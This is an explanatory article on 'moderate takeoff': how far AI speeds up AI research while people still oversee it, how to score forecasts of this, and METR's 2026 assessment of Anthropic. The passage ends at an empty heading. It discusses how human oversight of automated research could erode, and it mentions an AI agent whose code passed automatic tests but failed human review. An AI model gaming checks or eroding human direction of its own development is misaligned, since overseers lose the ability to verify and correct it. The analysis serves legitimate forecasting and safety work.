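# Moderate takeoff: forecasting AI-accelerated AI research under human oversight and physical limits

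## What a moderate takeoff is

A takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, and the term can also mean the speed of that change. In a moderate takeoff, progress is clearly faster than its earlier trend but slower than in a runaway. AI systems do a growing share of the research that produces better AI, but people still direct and check the work, and chips, electricity and money still limit the pace.

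### Good's argument and Bostrom's ratio

The idea goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by Irving John Good, a British mathematician then at Oxford. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Quotations of this passage often omit that condition, as does the one in History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*.

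Good's argument starts from a machine that can already do every intellectual task. It gives no estimate of how fast AI would then improve, and it leaves out the years in which AI does some of the research and people do the rest.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). AI Impacts, a project that researches the future of AI, lists his categories as fast (minutes to days), moderate (months or years), and slow (decades or centuries). The duration matters because it limits how people can respond. For example, a legislature has time to pass a law during a takeoff that lasts two years, but not during one that lasts an afternoon.

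Bostrom explained the speeds with a ratio, which *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to his chapter, gives as follows:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard it is to make the system smarter. The equation is true by definition, so a forecast depends on how these two terms change. Suppose the AI supplies the effort itself, so that optimisation power grows in proportion to intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, and every doubling takes the same time. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, the two cancel and growth is linear. If recalcitrance falls, each doubling takes less time than the last.

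Bostrom expected effort to rise, at first because success near the human level would attract interest and investment. Later the system would reach what he called the crossover, after which its own work contributes more to its improvement than people's work does. He also thought recalcitrance might well fall, since a machine could quickly read what humanity has written or expand onto more hardware. He concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff looked likely, though he did not rule out a slow one.

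The guide's author found this case weak. A project can benefit from unread text and spare hardware only once, and developers would probably have used both on the way to human-level AI. Events since 2014 support this objection, because language models learned from much of the public internet while they were still well short of human ability in most respects. The guide also gives an example of how small a feedback effect can be. If Google makes its search 10 per cent faster and its staff spend 0.5 per cent of their working hours on searches, the company saves 0.05 per cent of its work time, and its next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. Feedback would be strong only if a company drew most of its inputs from its own products.

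### How "slow" came to include "quick"

In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a different test for "slow takeoff". As AI Impacts quotes it, the test is that world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19 per cent a year, far above any rate on record for the world as a whole. The test depends on the order of the doublings, so a "slow" takeoff could still be very quick.

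Christiano argued that a somewhat worse version of transformative AI would be easier to build, so it would come first, and would have almost as large an impact. The most powerful systems would then arrive in a world that weaker ones had already transformed. The best counterargument he knew was the evolutionary step from chimpanzees to humans, which brought a disproportionate gain in power for the time it took. If AI just below human level is as little use in a laboratory as a chimpanzee, takeoff could be abrupt. Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science, whereas companies build their systems to be useful at every stage. AI companies now use their unfinished, error-prone systems in their own research every day, which fits his view better than the chimpanzee analogy but leaves open how fast later progress will be.

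In a LessWrong post, *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, Raemon (2024) complained that readers take "slow" to mean a distant or lengthy takeoff, when people who use the term mean a smooth one. A smooth takeoff may well finish at an earlier date, because AI helps to build AI throughout, whereas in an abrupt takeoff developers get little serious help from AI until near the end. Raemon proposed "smooth" and "sharp" instead.

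Tom Davidson, who published an early formal model of takeoff in 2023, also distinguished growth in what AI systems can do from growth in their effects. He expected economic effects to lag behind abilities as long as people keep control of the systems, because firms adopt new technology slowly, workers who stand to lose from it resist, and people hesitate to hand over decisions. He made an exception for AI research, since a company that builds a system can use it internally at once, with few rules in the way. A takeoff could therefore be well advanced inside a handful of companies while economic statistics barely changed.

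### Three conditions, and what breaks them

A moderate takeoff is a period in which AI measurably speeds up AI research, people still set the direction of that research and check its results, and physical inputs still limit its pace. These conditions are easier to check while events are under way than duration is. Timing a takeoff requires an agreed start and finish, and AI Impacts remarks that the criteria for a takeoff having occurred are generally ambiguous. A moderate takeoff might last months or years, as in Bostrom's scheme, but an AI that redesigned itself over six months with nobody in charge would meet his definition of moderate and not this one.

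In a moderate takeoff, the speed-up has to come from AI, and a steeper curve alone doesn't show that it does. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, compared several curves for four measures of AI ability, using data from 2023 onward, and found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of the measures. The apparent cause was the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. They brought a one-off jump and then a trend roughly two to three times as steep as that of other models. Human researchers could have produced that acceleration without AI's help.

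Counts of output mislead in a different way. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors added 8 times as much code a day to its shared codebase as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, points out that this does not mean 8 times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. The condition is not met if AI speeds up single tasks but not research as a whole.

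A moderate takeoff does not require full automation, so anyone who looks for danger only after full automation starts late. METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report on AI research and development (R&D) and criticized its argument for, among other things, overlooking substantial acceleration before full automation.

People can still direct heavily automated research if they choose what to pursue, understand what the systems have produced and have time to reject it. This could be true even if AI wrote every line of code. People lose that direction when staff approve experiments they cannot follow, or when a company finishes its checks after the next system is already in training. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), an account of a July 2025 workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank, describes how oversight could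 weaken. Heavily automated research would probably leave fewer results that people can read, and its speed would leave less time to read them, while competition pushed every company to hurry.

Some insiders think the point is near. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI R&D through international coordination. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reads their letter as a claim that the companies are close to fully automating that work. The signatories' inside knowledge gives the claim some weight, but it is still a judgement rather than a measurement.

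If better software alone can keep progress accelerating on a fixed stock of chips, physical inputs no longer limit it. Each gain would then make the next possible without a new data centre or power station. The writer Kevin Kelly, whom *Superintelligence 6* cites among the critics of a fast takeoff, doubted that anything like this could happen. He thought faster thinking would not speed progress very much because slower processes would soon hold it back. In the extreme case, where those processes cancel the whole gain, there would be no moderate takeoff either, because AI would not be speeding up research.

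### How a frontier model is made

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Developers start with an idea, write code, run experiments, carry out a large training run, evaluate the model and release it, returning to earlier stages many times. Toner and colleagues divide the research work between two jobs. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprising results and allocate computing power. Research engineers write and debug the code, monitor the runs and assemble the data.

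A research idea might be that a different mix of training text will make a model better at mathematics. AI can suggest such ideas, but any team has more of them than it can test, and people choose which ones get computing time.

At the time of the workshop, AI systems helped most clearly with coding. One successful machine-learning researcher there said that on well-chosen tasks a model did in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. Anthropic has written that its security engineers used to scan code by hand for 10 to 15 minutes to trace a problem, and that they resolve such problems three times as quickly with Claude. These anecdotes date from 2025, before the jump in merged code that Anthropic reported, and one comes from a company describing its own product. They are better evidence of where AI helps than of how much, and Toner and colleagues also cite a study in which AI tools slowed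 developers down in some cases.

The team then tests the idea at small scale. Much of this work is engineering, such as keeping runs from crashing, finding bugs, and building the environments in which a model learns by trial and error. An employee of a frontier company told the workshop that he was using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand such environments, far more than he could have made alone. When a result is strange, a scientist still has to decide whether it is a discovery or a mistake.

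Ideas that survive go into the large training run, which turns an enormous amount of data into a finished model. AI systems filter that data, but humans decide whether to start the run. That decision is serious because the run ties up expensive machines that the company could use for something else.

Evaluation measures what the new model can do and whether it is safe. People choose the tests and decide what counts as passing, but other AI models already do much of the grading, a practice researchers call "LLM-as-a-judge" (an LLM, or large language model, is the kind of system behind chatbots). Human control therefore depends on whether people check the models that do the grading.

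Company leaders then decide whom to release the model to and with which safeguards. Researchers often start working with a new model before the public gets it, so it can begin contributing to the next model while outsiders are still judging the old one.

### Compute and algorithmic efficiency

Researchers call computing power "compute", and they use it in three ways. Experimental compute goes into trying research ideas, usually in smaller runs than the final training. Training compute makes the final model, and inference compute runs that model each time somebody uses it. All three share the same limited hardware, so using more compute for one leaves less for the others.

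Now she finds a recipe that gives the same cake in half the baking time. That is a gain in algorithmic efficiency, which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so halving the compute doubles the efficiency. One simple measure is the training time a model needs to match GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, at predicting text. Better algorithms cut that time by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5 times a year. This figure covers one narrow skill, and a fuller account, according to the paper, would include what models can do with their training and how the gains vary with scale.

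Running AI systems that do research takes inference compute, and testing their ideas takes experimental compute. Both use the same supply of chips, so a company that runs too many of these systems could have too few chips left for their experiments.

### Four things that people confuse

"Recursive self-improvement", or RSI, has so many meanings that Cunningham and colleagues avoid basing their analysis on it. Some writers use it for any technology that contributes to its own improvement, and others only for one that has fully automated its own improvement. The term covers four separate ideas.

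In a feedback loop, a system's output later becomes one of its inputs. Most technologies have one. Engineers design computer chips on computers, for example, and AI has long had such loops. Toner and colleagues describe some observers who see using AI in AI research as equally mundane, like the move from paper to spreadsheets. They may be right about a given tool, but we can't tell how strong a loop is just from knowing that it exists.

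Full automation means that AI systems drive the entire research process. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish it from automatability, the stage at which AI could make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers, at the same cost. A company that reaches this stage may still keep its researchers because rules require them or habits change slowly. A moderate takeoff can therefore continue after the work becomes automatable, as long as people actually keep directing it.

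Self-sustaining acceleration means that progress keeps speeding up even when human labour, compute and other outside inputs stop growing. Cunningham and colleagues show why full automation may not be enough to bring this about, although Good and many after him treated it as sufficient. Progress in a fully automated laboratory can slow down if each new idea is harder to find than the last, or if a scarce input such as experimental compute limits the pace of research. Acceleration can also sustain itself for a while and then fade when a new bottleneck starts to limit progress.

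Cunningham and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" in a strict sense, to mean that capabilities go to infinity in finite time. Bostrom's ratio gives such a curve if the AI supplies the effort and recalcitrance halves whenever intelligence doubles. Each doubling then takes half as long as the one before, so if the first takes a year, infinitely many fit into two years. No real system could follow that curve to its end, so people also use the term more loosely to mean years of AI progress compressed into months or less.

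## Turning the scenario into a question that can be scored

Two people can disagree about whether AI will "greatly speed up" research, watch the same year go by, and both claim to have been right. A forecast needs a question that a stranger could settle from evidence, under rules fixed in advance. The central quantity is the progress multiplier:

progress multiplier = present rate of AI progress / rate in a stated baseline period

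A multiplier of 2 means one year now brings as much progress as two years did before. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, gives an example in which training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined gain of 9 times. Two such years give 9 × 9, so a year at double the rate gives 81 times, not 18. For anything that grows exponentially, a forecaster should therefore compare the number of doublings per year.

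### What to measure

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines each model's results on many benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems, into one score. Epoch AI estimates the models' abilities and the benchmarks' difficulties together, choosing the values that best fit all the known results. This puts two models on one scale even if nobody ran them on the same tests. The size of a point is a convention, but it doesn't affect a multiplier, because stretching the scale would change both rates by the same factor. A multiplier would be misleading if a point near the top of the scale stood for less ability than a point near the bottom.

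The index covers mostly tasks with answers that are easy to check. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) relays METR's caution that such scores may exaggerate real improvement. Scores can also understate it. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast on AI risk, notes that growth in AI's mathematics scores has not sped up much, even as AI solves problems that had stumped mathematicians for decades. A benchmark also stops separating models once they all score nearly perfectly on it. Epoch AI can add harder benchmarks, but the highest index scores then depend on the few that are still hard. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's best task-based evaluations of research ability had also saturated by then.

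METR's time horizon has a more natural unit. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR combined three sets of tasks, some of which take a person a second and others a full working day, and measured difficulty by the time a human expert needs. The horizon is the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time, and it changes greatly if a different success rate is chosen. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for that model at 50 per cent success, but 27 minutes at 80 per cent. The tasks are also mostly software work, on which AI companies concentrate. In May 2026 METR warned that readings above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and the best models had already reached that length. The horizon is therefore a good record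 of past progress, but it will be a poor measure for 2027 unless METR adds much longer tasks.

Algorithmic efficiency has no top score. But researchers measure it by the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability, and that level eventually takes so little compute that further savings are weak evidence about frontier models. Outsiders rarely see the recipes behind those models. The measure also excludes gains from using more compute. On Anthropic's figures, if compute keeps tripling each year, an overall gain of 81 times a year instead of 9 requires algorithmic efficiency to rise 27 times instead of 3. Since 81 is 9 × 9 and 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, efficiency must improve at three times its old rate for overall progress to double its rate, and a forecaster who confuses the two measures could be off by 50%.

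The last candidate is the share of research that AI does. 80,000 Hours reports that Claude did almost none of Anthropic's research work end to end early in 2026 and about a quarter by August, with people supervising. Anthropic used its own models to sort the work into levels of automation, so the figure depends on how those models classified the work and on what counts as a piece of work. The share also doesn't measure speed, since a company could give half its research to AI to save money and progress no faster than before. And it can't rise above 100 per cent, though progress might still be accelerating at that point. The share is useful evidence about what causes a speed-up, but the ECI is a better measure of the speed-up itself because it is public, covers many skills, and can still rise.

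### The baseline and the band

A forecaster can double the multiplier just by choosing a slower period to compare with. METR originally estimated that horizons doubled every 7 months, which is about 3.3-fold growth a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 post on a forum for AI researchers and forecasters, puts the doubling time for models released since 2024 at about 3.5 months, or roughly 10-fold growth a year. It also finds that the ECI began to rise about twice as fast in early 2024. The newer trend has a multiplier of 2 when compared with the older one, but if the newer trend is itself the baseline, the multiplier is 1, which means no acceleration.

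METR faced this problem in its November 2026 review of Anthropic, which estimated that the company was progressing at roughly twice its rate between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae, METR cautioned that growth from 2023 to 2025 might have been unusually low, which would make later progress look fast by comparison.

The question must also specify whether to compare progress with the past or with what it would be now without AI. Suppose progress used to run at 15 points a year and would now drop to 10 because good ideas are getting harder to find, but AI assistance brings it back to 15. The multiplier is then 1 relative to the past and 1.5 relative to progress without AI. The second figure is closer to what AI contributes, but it depends on a rate nobody can observe. A question that other people must resolve should therefore take its number from the historical record and treat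 whether AI caused the change as a separate condition.

Epoch AI has measured a pace of about 15 ECI points a year for the best models since spring 2024. With 15 points as the baseline, a speed-up of 1.5 to 10 times would mean 22.5 to 150 points a year.

The lower limit has to be high enough that measurement error rarely decides the answer. METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores grew at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. With that much uncertainty, a lower limit of 1.1 would be too low. The upper limit is more arbitrary. At ten times the old pace, people would have about five weeks to check what they once had a year to check, and it is hard to see how they could still direct the work in practice.

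### How long it must last, and whose models count

Progress comes in steps because companies release models one at a time. Suppose the trend stays at 15 points a year, but one unusually large training run adds another 6 points. Over six months, the best score rises by 13.5 points, which is an annual rate of 27 points and a multiplier of 1.8. The same jump gives a multiplier of 1.4 over a full year and 1.2 over two years. A six-month question would therefore resolve Yes because of a single model.

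The philosopher Toby Ord makes this kind of objection to METR's result. Claude Mythos came from a much bigger training run, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. 80,000 Hours reports that, after allowing for that jump, the scores show progress only about 1.4 times as fast. With a lower limit of 1.5, the same scores would give No on Ord's reading and Yes on METR's. The reply to Ord is that METR relied more on other evidence, which Anthropic redacted. That may well be right, but the public can't settle the matter without seeing that evidence. A longer window would help distinguish a lasting change in pace from a one-off jump, whose effect fades with time.

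The answer also depends on whether unreleased models count. Anthropic had put its speed-up at 1.7 times in the documentation for Haiku 5.5, and METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased Anthropic models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, with training runs that ended between July and October 2026. The newsletter thezvi adds that one could still argue from the public models alone that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. Internal models give earlier warning and are the ones used for the research, but outsiders can check their scores only if the company lets them.

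Anthropic's speed-up looks smaller when its models are compared with other companies' models rather than with its own earlier ones. METR suggested that Anthropic may have been catching up, or may have tuned its models to the tests less than its rivals did. A company that is catching up can double its own pace while the frontier moves no faster than before. A question about a takeoff should therefore use the safer measure, the best released model from any company, and a separate question should cover internal models.

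### What would show that people are still in charge

A company's stated intentions are weak evidence here. In a share-offering document of 2 November 2026, Anthropic said it did not plan to let Claude design and improve frontier models entirely on its own without effective human supervision, even if that became technically possible. *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), an account of the filing by the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, reports that Anthropic was considering a policy change to keep such development under human control. Interviews are somewhat better evidence. Anthropic staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly as an assistant, with some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

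Tests of ability don't show who is directing the work either. Anthropic's policy, for example, includes a test of whether the company's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost.

An outside evaluator could get better evidence from what people do, by looking up who approved each large training run and how often reviewers rejected AI's work. A rejection rate near zero could mean that the work was excellent or that nobody checked it. To tell which, the evaluator could plant faulty results and count how many the reviewers catch.

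### A sample question

These choices lead to a draft like the following, written as an illustration.

*Will a moderate takeoff occur in 2027 or 2028?* The question resolves Yes if some period of twelve months, within the two calendar years, meets all four conditions:

1. The highest ECI score of any publicly released model, from any company, rises by at least 22.5 and at most 150 points.
2. It rises by no more than 37.5 points in any three months of that period.
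3. An outside evaluator, with access to internal data at a company that held the highest score during the period, concludes publicly that AI caused more than half of the increase over the baseline of 15 points a year.
4. The same evaluator finds that employees of that company decided on every large training run, and that its reviewers caught most of the faulty results that the evaluator had planted.

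A model counts from the day of its release. The judge uses the scores that Epoch AI publishes on 31 March 2029, and converts the baseline and limits if Epoch AI has changed the scale. The question is void if the index no longer exists, or if the first two conditions hold but no evaluator has reported by that date. In every other case it resolves No.

The second condition is meant to catch a late burst. If scores rose 20 points in nine months and 100 in the next three, the total of 120 would fit the band, even though the pace in the last quarter was 400 points a year. If the evaluator's report is missing, the question is void rather than No, because forecasters would otherwise be betting partly on corporate secrecy. There is no clause for chips and electricity because no public figure would show whether they still limit the pace. The upper limits are an imperfect substitute for such a clause.

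Suppose the best score rises by 20 points in the fastest twelve months, with no sudden burst, and the evaluator's findings satisfy the last two conditions under either baseline. The second column below keeps the baseline of 15. The ECI has risen about twice as fast since 2024 as it did before, so the third column uses 7.5 as a rough figure for the earlier pace.

| | Baseline of 15 points a year | Baseline of 7.5 points a year |
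|---|---|---|
| Band of 1.5 to 10 times | 22.5 to 150 points | 11.25 to 75 points |
| Multiplier for a rise of 20 points | 1.33 | 2.67 |
| Resolution | No | Yes |

Under the older baseline, a year at the familiar pace of 15 points would exceed the lower limit, so someone could win that bet without any new acceleration.

### Anthropic's threshold: two years of progress in one

Anthropic has had a similar question since at least March 2025 and has revised it repeatedly. The March 2025 version used effective training compute, which combines gains from more computing and better methods. Anthropic estimated that this had grown about 35-fold a year from early 2018 to early 2024, so two years' growth in one would be roughly a 1,000-fold increase. In February 2026 it asked more simply whether AI could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers could take this to mean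 either twice the progress or twice the output per researcher. Anthropic (2026) explained in its history of the policy that it meant twice the progress, and changed the text in April.

The July 2026 version, 3.4, has two routes to the threshold, the replacement of all research staff and "dramatic acceleration". For the second, Anthropic must "observe or expect double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities". The doubling is measured against two baselines that exclude significant help from AI. These are the rate Anthropic would expect and "the fastest rate of extended progress" it has seen, which a footnote defines as lasting at least three model generations. It must also be plausible that the doubling is "substantially attributable to the automation of research and/or engineering", such that even greater acceleration would be likely if the trend continued.

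The July revision also settled whether to measure progress against an imagined world without AI. Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed if overall progress were steady or slowing, even if it were much faster than it would be without AI tools. The company conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) says AI had made research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. METR then analyzed Anthropic's internal data and, according to 80,000 Hours, got a result of 1.97.

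The August sentence could be strictly true, since 1.97 is less than 2, but a reader would hardly guess from it that the company might be within 2 per cent of its own threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". METR's published interval of 1.5 to 2.8, though, is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2.03.

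After reading her colleagues' report and the policy, Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom thezvi quotes, thought that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Her case is stronger if March 2024 to October 2025 is the right baseline. The policy requires using the fastest extended stretch as the baseline, so if an earlier run of three model generations was faster, the multiplier would be lower.

On 2 November, Anthropic said in its share-offering filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic amended the filing on 10 November to say that it had met the threshold. The company based this on its expectations for later models and on how fast it was progressing overall, not on anything its current models had shown. The day before the amendment, Anthropic had said in the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider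 that model to have met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain.

Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. The policy allows for this with the words "or expect". That wording is useful because a company that waits for proof may prepare too late, but it makes a forecast harder to score. Anthropic can cross the threshold by changing its mind about models that nobody outside has seen, and outsiders can't show that the change came too early or too late.

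Anthropic made the statement while preparing to sell shares to the public. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, describes an offering of 825 million shares at an expected $70 to $78 each, or about $58 billion to $64 billion. Sceptics could say that a company preparing such a sale gains by seeming close to a breakthrough, but the announcement also drew attention to the costly safeguards that Anthropic had said it would have in place by then. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish had promised on 5 November that the company would publish its own analysis of its speed and of where it stood against the policy. For others to score the claim, that analysis would have to give the baseline period, the models it counts, and the rate Anthropic expects from the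 next ones.

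## Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research now

Estimates of the present speed-up range from a 19 per cent slowdown to a twelvefold gain, mostly because researchers measured different things at different dates. Some timed single tasks, others asked people how productive they felt or counted lines of code, and very few could see how fast a whole company was progressing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the fullest attempt to measure progress across a whole company.

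### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis. The team held about 15 interviews and saw benchmark scores, training-compute figures, headcounts, spending on AI agents and internal surveys. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list of this material and its remark that in a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information it considered too sensitive.

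The main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scores of Anthropic's models began rising faster around October 2025, and METR estimates that they have since risen 1.9 times as fast as before. Anthropic had earlier estimated this ratio as at least 1.5 in the documentation for Opus 5.5, and as 1.7 for Haiku 5.5 a few weeks later. The first estimate was only a minimum, and METR added three unreleased models for its own, so the increase in the estimates doesn't show that the speed-up itself grew over a few weeks.

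The 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 reflects the noise in the scores under one method of analysis. METR also varied the method, for example by changing the benchmarks or leaving out certain models, and the estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). An estimate of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration, but according to 80,000 Hours, almost every variant came out near 2, so the lowest value looks like an outlier. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, and that a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising.

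That judgement went against METR's expectations. Research tends to bring diminishing returns, and AI progress depends heavily on growing compute, so METR thought a marked acceleration would require a remarkable expansion of some other input. After seeing the internal evidence, most of the project's staff came to believe in the doubling, although they still disagreed among themselves.

They could be too high or too low. Like the public index, AECI is weighted towards checkable tasks, so it may exaggerate progress. But it has sometimes risen more slowly than the models' real-world effects, and METR saw signs that some growth rates had recently increased again.

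### Compute, and Ord's objection

Anthropic's training runs were already getting larger before October 2025, so the earlier slope includes the benefit of that growth. Compute could explain the steeper slope since then only if it had started growing faster. METR had training-compute data for many parts of the process and was confident that no such change caused the acceleration.

This answers only part of Toby Ord's objection. Ord estimates the pace at about 1.4 after allowing for the one large training run behind Claude Mythos. Compute can grow steadily on average but still arrive in jumps, and Mythos looks like a large one. The writer Benjamin Todd observes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggests that the model is about five times as large.

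A rough calculation illustrates how much the Mythos jump might add to the measured speedup. Todd reads Anthropic's index as showing that Mythos brought six months of progress in two, which put it four months ahead of trend. At 1.9 times the old pace, a year brings about eleven extra months of progress. Subtracting the four months due to Mythos leaves seven, or about 1.6 times the old pace, which is between Ord's figure and METR's. This estimate is probably too low, because it removes a big training run from the new period but none from the old one. Ord's correction has the same weakness unless it also adjusts the years before October 2025.

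Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that METR relied mainly on redacted evidence. METR has also said that this evidence made it take the doubling more seriously, but outsiders cannot check the evidence.

A better reply uses the published scores. If Mythos were a single jump, later models should have returned to the old slope, and Zvi argues that the scores of the three unreleased models rule this out. Three models from a few months are not many, but later models' scores are the right evidence for testing Ord's reading. Each further release will make it easier to confirm or reject.

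### A late arrival of reasoning models?

Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimate for Anthropic fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. The lower figure is the misleading one if Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, but not if Anthropic was just catching up with them.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist proposes a version of the catching-up explanation. OpenAI's models started to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when large-scale reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, produced the first reasoning models. Anthropic's models sped up by about the same amount, but not until late 2025. So each company sped up once, and the industry did not double its pace twice. On this view, Anthropic benefited from reasoning models a year later than OpenAI, and METR's baseline of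 March 2024 to October 2025 covers the period when Anthropic did not yet have that benefit.

This account also weakens one argument for AI's role. 80,000 Hours points out that the speed-up began at about the time Claude became able to write code by itself for hours, but better reinforcement learning could have both raised the scores and improved Claude's coding.

Some public evidence supports METR. The economist Karthik Tadepalli used public data to check the comparison with other companies, expecting to cast doubt on the result, and said he came away convinced. METR also thinks that causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025, so its position is closer to nostalgebraist's than it first appears. They disagree mainly about why the faster pace has lasted.

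METR tentatively estimates that AI now accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If Anthropic's pace is 1.9 times its old one, AI supplies about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without AI's contribution the pace would be about 1.2 times the old one. New data, extra staff or a research breakthrough might have started the rise, according to 80,000 Hours, but they do not explain why it has continued.

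Little published evidence supports the 80 per cent figure. One researcher described finding promising directions because people can "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". Others reported early signs of Claude doing major research on its own in several parts of the training process. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had found that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training by itself. This finding is good evidence that people still lead the work, but it doesn't measure how much slower they would be without Claude.

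### What Anthropic redacted

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material, and several of them did. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, says the redacted material includes the reasons for crediting most of the speed-up to AI. She took no part in the project and has not read the unredacted version.

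Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. McCandlish conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but he thought publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other companies how to achieve it. The worry is reasonable, but the redactions let the company under examination choose which evidence the public could use to judge the examination. METR acknowledges that people must rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Even with all the evidence, researchers at METR and Anthropic were unsure how to fit it together.

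Anthropic's private view seems to have been close to METR's before the visit began. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the confidential version of the August risk report gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The two estimates are not independent, because METR worked from Anthropic's data and with Anthropic's specialists.

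McCandlish's promised analysis would be most useful here if it gave the training compute for each point on the AECI line, because outsiders could then test Ord's correction.

### Randomised trials

Unlike a trend line, a randomised trial can isolate the effect of AI. Researchers randomly choose which real tasks a developer may do with AI, so any large difference in average time should come from the tools rather than the choice of tasks.

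METR (2025) ran such a trial with experienced open-source developers and the AI tools of early 2025. Tasks took 19 per cent longer when the developers could use AI, although they believed it was making them faster. METR also had an AI agent attempt a few of the same tasks by itself, and its code often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed human review. This is a reason for caution about AECI too, because a model can get better at passing automatic tests without producing work that a colleague would accept.

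The earlier finding of a slowdown is now mostly of historical interest. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a follow-up with newer models, in which the data suggest that AI makes developers materially faster. However, METR no longer trusts the method to measure the size of the speedup. Some developers declined to take part because they expected AI to speed up their work, and others withheld particular tasks for the same reason. The trial therefore missed many of the cases in which AI would have helped most, so the true speedup was probably larger than the raw data suggest.

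Many developers also now run several AI agents at once, which makes it hard to measure how long they spend on each task. For example, someone might start three jobs, go to a meeting and then check all three. A trial could avoid this problem by assigning whole weeks to be worked with or without AI, but it would then need far more participants, and few people would agree to work without AI for that long.

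Even perfect versions of these trials would not fully measure how much AI speeds up frontier research, because they study people maintaining open-source software. Frontier researchers also wait for training runs and decide which results to believe.

### What people say about their own work

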